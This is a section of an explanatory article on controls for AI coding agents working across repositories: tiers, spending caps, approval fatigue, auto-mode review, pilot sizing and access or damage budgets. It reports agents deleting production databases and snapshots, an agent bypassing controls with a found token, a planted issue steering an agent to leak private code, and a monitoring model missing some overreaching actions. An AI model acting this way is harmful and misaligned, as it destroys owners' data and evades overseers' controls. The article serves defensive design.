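*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) lists three more losses. One agent wiped a production database during a code freeze, another responded to a warning about the database's structure by deleting 87 tables, and a third deleted an Amazon database together with its snapshots. A code freeze protects data only if the database rejects changes during the freeze. Giving the agent an account that could not delete tables would have prevented the second loss, and keeping the snapshots under a separate account would have made the third recoverable. Madden works for Prisma, which sells database tools, but the incidents fit his view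 that the tools are to blame rather than the agents.

None of these agents spread a bad change across several repositories. The deleted files belonged to one project on one machine, and the other losses were databases. GitHub's merge-queue bug damaged hundreds of repositories, but no agent caused it. In the Pacman demonstration, which researchers set up, an agent went from one repository into others but only read them.

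The cases therefore support credential limits and separate backups much more directly than merge order or coordinated reverts. The lack of a public multi-repository accident is only slightly reassuring, because Cursor's multi-repository environments date from May 2026 and a company that reverts a bad migration before customers notice has little reason to report it publicly.

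## How teams choose the limits and when they loosen them

Every control on the rename run needs a setting, such as which repositories the agent can change and which merges need a person's approval. A team that has never run an agent across repositories has no data for choosing those settings, so it usually starts with the vendor's defaults. Many teams probably keep the defaults, since very few of the workflows in the 2022 study of GitHub's CI service declared their own permissions.

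### Vendor defaults

Once an administrator turns on Copilot cloud agent, it is available in all the company's repositories except those that belong to managed user accounts and those where somebody has disabled it. GitHub says scheduled and event-triggered automations are also on by default at the organisation level. An administrator who wants to try the agent only on reports therefore also has to limit which repositories it is available in.

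Large companies with several organisations on GitHub can use labels to choose which ones get Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's *Enable Copilot cloud agent via custom properties* (2026) warns that GitHub reads the labels only once, when the administrator saves the setting. If an organisation later starts handling payments and the company changes its label, the agent stays enabled there.

Claude Code used to require approval before it edited a file or ran a command. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the current project, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent can read files and edit the project without review, because version control can undo the edits.

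By default, that model trusts only the repository the developer is working in, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. For the rename, the developer would have to add the other three. Trusting the company's whole GitHub organisation takes one line, but it also covers the 296 repositories unrelated to the task.

A vendor can't know which of a customer's repositories charges credit cards. The company has to add that information itself.

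### Tiers of repositories

Teams usually sort repositories into tiers by how much harm a failure would cause, and set stricter limits on the higher tiers. Amazon is a prominent example, although much of the public information comes from leaked documents. After a series of outages in its online shop, Amazon began 90 days of extra checks on about 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that a senior vice president called this "controlled friction".

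The role of AI in those outages is disputed. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing this rule. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

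Both accounts are compatible with extra checks on the most important systems. These checks apply regardless of who or what wrote the code, which helps when an engineer may have typed a change that an AI tool suggested. Amazon has published no figures on whether the checks reduced outages. After a separate incident, Amazon published one rule for its cloud business, which now requires a second person to review production access.

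The company in the rename example could use three tiers:

| Tier | Repository | Cost of a bad change | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billing | Wrong charges, which the company has to refund | Review by a billing engineer; no live payment key in the run |
| 1 | Client library | Failures in every program that uses it, including copies outside the company | A person approves the new interface and publishes each version |
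| 2 | Checkout | Lost sales until the old version is back | One review; gradual deployment |
| 3 | Reports | Wrong internal figures until someone reverts the change | Automatic merging if the plan and combined tests have passed |

The library's tier should reflect the programs that depend on it. Teams can easily put it in the wrong tier because it is small and holds no customer data. A run that can write to several tiers should also follow the strictest tier's rules on secrets and untrusted text, because one agent has access to all of those tiers.

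tianpan.co's *The Coding Agent Autonomy Curve* sorts actions instead of repositories. Its seven tiers run from reading a file, through pushing to a branch and merging, to changing every production machine at once. Reading needs no approval, merging needs an explicit one, and for production changes a person has to press the button. The article also recommends that an agent never act faster than the team can recover. If it takes 45 minutes to revert and redeploy checkout, an agent shouldn't merge into checkout every 30 seconds.

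This advice comes from one author, who gives no data. The rule about recovery is still useful because a team can measure its own recovery time in an afternoon. Thoughtworks gives no data either for its advice on human confirmation, which also covers changes to database structures and public interfaces.

### Caps from past runs

GitHub's *Billing* recommends using the cost of a workflow's most expensive recent run as a conservative spending cap. The sample command lists the last five runs. This is better than guessing, but five runs is a very small sample. If the work stays the same and costs vary at random, the next run is as likely as any of those five to be the most expensive of the six, so the cap would stop one run in six. With 20 past runs, it would stop about one in 21.

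A team that bases a spending cap on past runs should leave out any that got stuck, then add a margin to the most expensive of the rest. Suppose the last five runs cost 310, 340, 355, 390 and 900 credits, and the agent spent most of the 900 rerunning a broken test. A cap of 900 would allow the same waste again, so the team might set it at 500.

A cap that a team recalculates from recent runs can also become too tight over time. No run can go much over the current cap, so once older runs drop out of the calculation, the new maximum will be about the same or lower. The team should count how many runs hit the cap and raise it if those runs were doing useful work.

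A one-off rename has no past runs to copy, so its caps have to come from preview runs.

### When limits are too tight

An agent that can read only the billing repository may pass that repository's tests and report success without discovering that the reports repository also uses `customer_id`. A company-wide search script can find those other uses without expanding the agent's read access.

Stricter checks can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) measured this for a system that checks each action against the declared task, the agent's permissions and what it has already done. In 949 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. The tasks involved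 office work, banking, travel and Slack, so the loss could be larger or smaller for code. In a related test of 609 combinations, the system blocked every attempt to send data out.

People may also respond to tight limits by removing them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A limit that interrupts developers every minute may therefore protect less than a looser one they leave on.

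### Approval by habit

Users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 article on how it built auto mode. By August, they were approving 97 percent. These rates alone don't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and deserve approval.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Each tester worked on a coding task with Claude Code, and at some point in the session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

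The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they may have been less careful than with their own code. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, the decline during a session is hard to explain except by habit or tiredness, and it matches what happened to repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests.

Auto mode also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the reviewing model on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the model let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had not agreed to have the branch's history overwritten. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

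After a block, Claude Code normally looks for a safer way to continue, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total it asks a person. If the run is unattended, it ends at that point because nobody is there to answer. This can leave the rename half finished, as can running out of credits.

Users were much more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Many of those rejections were presumably about quality or taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. This supports having a person review the plan for the rename instead of the individual shell commands.

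### How large the first wave should be

Confirmation of the plan won't catch every mistake in a large migration, so teams change a few repositories first and check the results. Suppose an agent's change would be faulty in a fraction *q* of the repositories. If the team picks *k* of them at random for the pilot, the chance that all *k* are fine is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The chance that the pilot includes at least one faulty repository is therefore:

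1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

| Share of repositories with the fault | Pilot of 5 | Pilot of 10 | Pilot of 20 | Pilot needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 299 |

A pilot of five repositories is reasonable for finding common faults but nearly useless for rare ones. The formula assumes a very large set of repositories, but the error is small for a set of 100. If 20 of the 100 have the fault, a pilot of five includes at least one of them 68 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent under the formula.

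A pilot reveals a fault only if tests or reviewers catch it. If they catch it only half the time in each affected repository, the chance of finding it in a pilot of five repositories falls from 67 to 41 percent. Better tests can therefore help more than a larger pilot, which also does more damage when there is a fault. A pilot of ten repositories would contain two bad changes on average, compared with one in a pilot of five.

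GitHub's Dependabot rollout handles repositories in weekly batches of up to five. GitHub tells the orchestrator to start with simple repositories, then move to those with open security alerts, then complex ones, and finally those whose existing update tools conflict with Dependabot. A simple repository has one `package.json` file and fewer than 50 dependencies.

Suppose 60 of the 100 repositories are simple, 25 are complex, and the agent makes a mistake in 20 of the complex ones because they contain several packages. If the team starts with the simple repositories, five a week, the mistake can't appear in the first 60. After those 12 clean weeks, the team might raise the cap to 50 and send the faulty change to all 20 repositories in one run.

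Starting with simple repositories makes the changes easy to review, and the first few repositories are enough to find a missing permission or a badly configured token. But the next wave should include some repositories of every kind. In this example, two complex repositories chosen at random would include a faulty one 97 percent of the time, so they are a better test than five chosen from the whole set.

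To turn a cap of five into a wave, the team also needs a check between batches, because GitHub's schedule starts the orchestrator again the following Monday whether or not the previous five changes worked. The check must prevent the next batch from starting until people have merged the previous one and the affected services have run long enough to include any infrequent jobs, such as a monthly one in reports.

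The rename affects three services, but the payment company's field appears only in billing, so a pilot in the reports service can't reveal the worst mistake. The team should therefore read and test billing's change before merging anything. It can then merge the change to reports first, which looks like the safest place to start and would limit the damage from an ordinary bug.

### Widening what an agent may do

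The same formula shows how much to trust a clean record. If 59 randomly chosen repositories have had no faults, the true fault rate could still be 5 percent. As a rough rule, after *n* clean changes the rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After ten clean changes it could still be 30 percent, so ten are too few to justify stopping review.

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, based only on evidence from that class. Fifty good documentation changes are no reason to let an agent merge changes to billing. Some actions should always need approval, however good the agent's record. Jarmak labels the recommended starting values for new systems as personal defaults, not measured effects.

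Teams should also run a new pilot when they change the model or rewrite the prompt, because the old record comes from a different system. This is inconvenient when vendors release models every few months. A team could keep a small set of past migrations, including a few that went wrong, and run each new model on copies of them before restoring the old limits.

A company that moves a workflow up GitHub's ladder from reports to real writes should be equally willing to move it back down after an incident, a run of reverts or a rise in blocked actions. If people need a meeting to tighten a limit but can loosen it with one click, the limits will probably get looser over time whatever the evidence shows.

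### Elastic least privilege

Tiers and caps are fixed until somebody changes them, but an agent's needs change during a single task. It may need to read a repository for an hour and write to it for two minutes. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with little access and pays for more from a budget. A trusted service outside the model issues the credentials and keeps the accounts. The scheme has five parts:

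- The baseline is the access the agent always has, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most access it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations at any price. The organisation's security team sets it.
- A lease gives the agent extra access for a limited time. In the suggested settings, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
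- The budget pays for everything above the baseline and refills continuously. If it runs out, the agent loses all its extra access.

The scheme charges for access the agent holds, even if it doesn't use it. The cost per minute is:

cost = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

Each *w* measures the power of one piece of access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading a repository, 3 for writing to it and 9 for administering it. Each *h* accounts for repeated requests. It starts at 1, rises with every earlier request and falls over time.

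The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the example, the ceiling is the Agents Rule of Two, which allows an agent at most two of three properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and an outside or state-changing channel. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one property and 3 when it has two, and the service refuses any request that would add the third. Each property still counts after the access has ended.

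#### Fixing a build

In the first example, a user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so *s* starts at 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds the second property, which raises *s* to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

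The agent first reads the code to find the problem and asks for write access only when it is ready to make the fix. The surcharge for this second request raises the price from 12 to about 14. After pushing the fix, the agent gives up both read and write access.

| Minutes | Access | Units a minute | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read | 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | About 14 | 84 |
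| Total | | | 93 |

Asking for both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240 units. Releasing them after the same 12 minutes would have reduced that to 144, so most of the saving comes from giving the access back promptly.

#### A planted request for private code

In the second example, the agent summarises issues in another public repository, and one issue contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it, as in the Pacman leak. The user has 48 private repositories, and the agent asks to read another one every minute.

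Private code is sensitive data, so *s* rises to 3. The surcharge for repeated requests also grows, and by the eighth repository the agent is using 49.3 units a minute and doesn't have enough left for a ninth. The agent's owner then gets one message asking for access to 22 private repositories. That request should look suspicious, because the task only needed a summary of issues. A few minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

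The agent also tries twice to open a public pull request containing what it has read. The ceiling blocks both attempts, including the second, which the agent makes after losing access to the private repositories.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the scheme, and the timeline comes from a short simulation, not an experiment with real agents. In the simulation, the ceiling stopped the leak, while the budget only reduced how much private code the agent could collect.

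#### What the budget guarantees

The total extra access an agent can hold over a period is limited to its starting budget, plus the refill, plus any additions its owner approves. In the examples, the budget holds 600 units and refills by 5 a minute, so an agent could use at most 900 units in one hour without its owner's approval. That is enough to read up to 15 repositories for the whole hour, and fewer once the multiplier applies.

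This limits exposure but not harm, because an agent can copy a private repository in seconds, and losing access after 11 minutes doesn't undo that. Parkinson and colleagues say that access whose misuse can't be undone belongs in the ceiling or should need approval each time. The guarantee also holds only if every route to the repositories goes through the service. An agent that found an old token in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, would bypass the service.

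With the same settings, the rename would use 24 units a minute if all four repositories were private and the agent held read and write access to them throughout. A full budget would last about 32 minutes. If the agent edited its clones with read access and asked for write access only when it was ready to push, it would use 6 units a minute for most of the run. The lower rate would encourage this safer way of working if the agent responds to it. In the earlier experiment with privilege labels, models chose powerful tools somewhat less often when they could see a cost, but nobody has tested a budget like this one.

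If an agent leases the same access in most of its recent tasks, the service suggests adding it to the baseline permanently. The owner has to judge the risk before deciding, because frequent use shows only that the agent needs the access. The service also suggests removing baseline access that the agent no longer uses.

### Budgets for damage

Two other proposals charge for possible damage instead of time. In *Bounded Agents*, each resource gets a blast-radius score between 0 and 1:

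score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope measures how many people or systems a failure would affect. Companies can change the default weights. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. Each run has a limit on the total score it can use, and the agent can reach only resources whose scores fit within what remains. When the agent delegates work, the sub-agent gets a smaller limit, 70 percent of its parent's by default, and what the parent has already used counts against it.

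Invented scores for the rename show how this would work:

| Repository | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Checkout | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Client library | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Billing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

The four scores add up to 2.10. If the run's ceiling is 2.00 and each pull request counts its repository's score toward it, the agent can change any three repositories but not the fourth, leaving the rename half-finished, which the team wants to avoid. It would be better to compare the total with the ceiling before the run starts and ask a person if the total is higher.

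Muruaga proves that under these rules a sub-agent's reach can't be greater than its parent's. The proof doesn't establish whether the scores are right. The benchmark results are also mostly due to other parts of the system, which block forbidden combinations and actions outside the declared task. Muruaga tested the delegation rules on 99 constructed scenarios and has no data from production.

A budget for each run doesn't limit a company's total loss, because the company may start hundreds of runs. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes one budget shared by all of a company's agents. Before an agent acts, a trusted system estimates the loss that would remain after any refund or repair. It then subtracts that loss from the budget, or refuses the action if too little of the budget is left.

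Mohammadi tested this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could spend up to $50,000 on an order, and the company could tolerate a total loss of $250,000. When a price alert prompted all of them to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents it was 48 times the limit. The shared account kept the total at about half the limit in both cases.

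Like the purchasing agents, the workers in a migration all follow the same prompt. Each may open one small pull request that passes every check, while the company ends up with 300 copies of the same mistake. A shared account could stop the rollout at, say, the twentieth unproven change. A limit on open pull requests could also do this and is easier to build, but it would count a change to reports the same as a change to billing.

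The simulation also tested an emergency stop that halted all the agents once losses reached the limit. When loss reports were delayed, the total still reached 2.2 times the limit. A team that plans to stop a rollout when something breaks is likely to have a similar problem, since a faulty change may be in dozens of repositories before the first customer complains.

| | Elastic least privilege | *Bounded Agents* | Irreversibility Budget |
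|---|---|---|---|
| What uses up the budget | Access held over time | The scores of affected resources | Estimated loss after repair |
| Who shares it | One owner's agent and its sub-agents | The agents in one session | All of a company's agents |
| When it refills | Continuously | Not during the session | At the start of each period |
| Evidence so far | An illustrative simulation | Benchmarks, mainly of other parts | A simulation of purchasing |

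### Who assigns the weights

All three schemes depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. In the rename, lowering billing's irreversibility from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce the total from 2.10 to 1.98, which would bring the whole run under the ceiling. Someone might argue for 0.5 because billing can revert its code in minutes, or for 0.8 because the company can't easily undo wrong charges, and the formula provides no way to decide between them.

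Muruaga suggests having experts rank actions by risk, and also using past incidents if a company has enough of them. Parkinson and colleagues note that their limit on exposure holds for any positive weights. Bad weights would still change how much access the budget allows and how often an agent has to ask its owner.

In Mohammadi's simulations, when the system charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs without any warning. When it charged four times the correct amount, only 5 percent of the proposed spending went through, which people would notice at once. This is a good reason to set weights too high at first. But if high weights result in one person getting dozens of approval requests a day, that person will start to approve them by habit.

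Loss estimates that are correct for single actions can be too low for a large migration. In the simulation, the system usually expected to recover 75 percent of a purchase. When the event that triggered the purchases also cut recovery to 25 percent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs while the account still appeared safe. Similarly, the billing team may need ten minutes to revert one pull request, but if teams had to revert the same change in 50 repositories on the same afternoon, the work could take days because they would all need the same library maintainer and test machines.

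The person who starts a run shouldn't set its weights, because low weights make their own work easier. The teams that own the repositories know best what they can't undo, but each may rate its own service as critical. The owners could propose scores, and a central team could compare them using records of incidents and recovery times. For four repositories, the three tiers and one approved plan would give much the same protection as weights with far less work. Weights become worth the effort when hundreds of runs compete for the same few reviewers.
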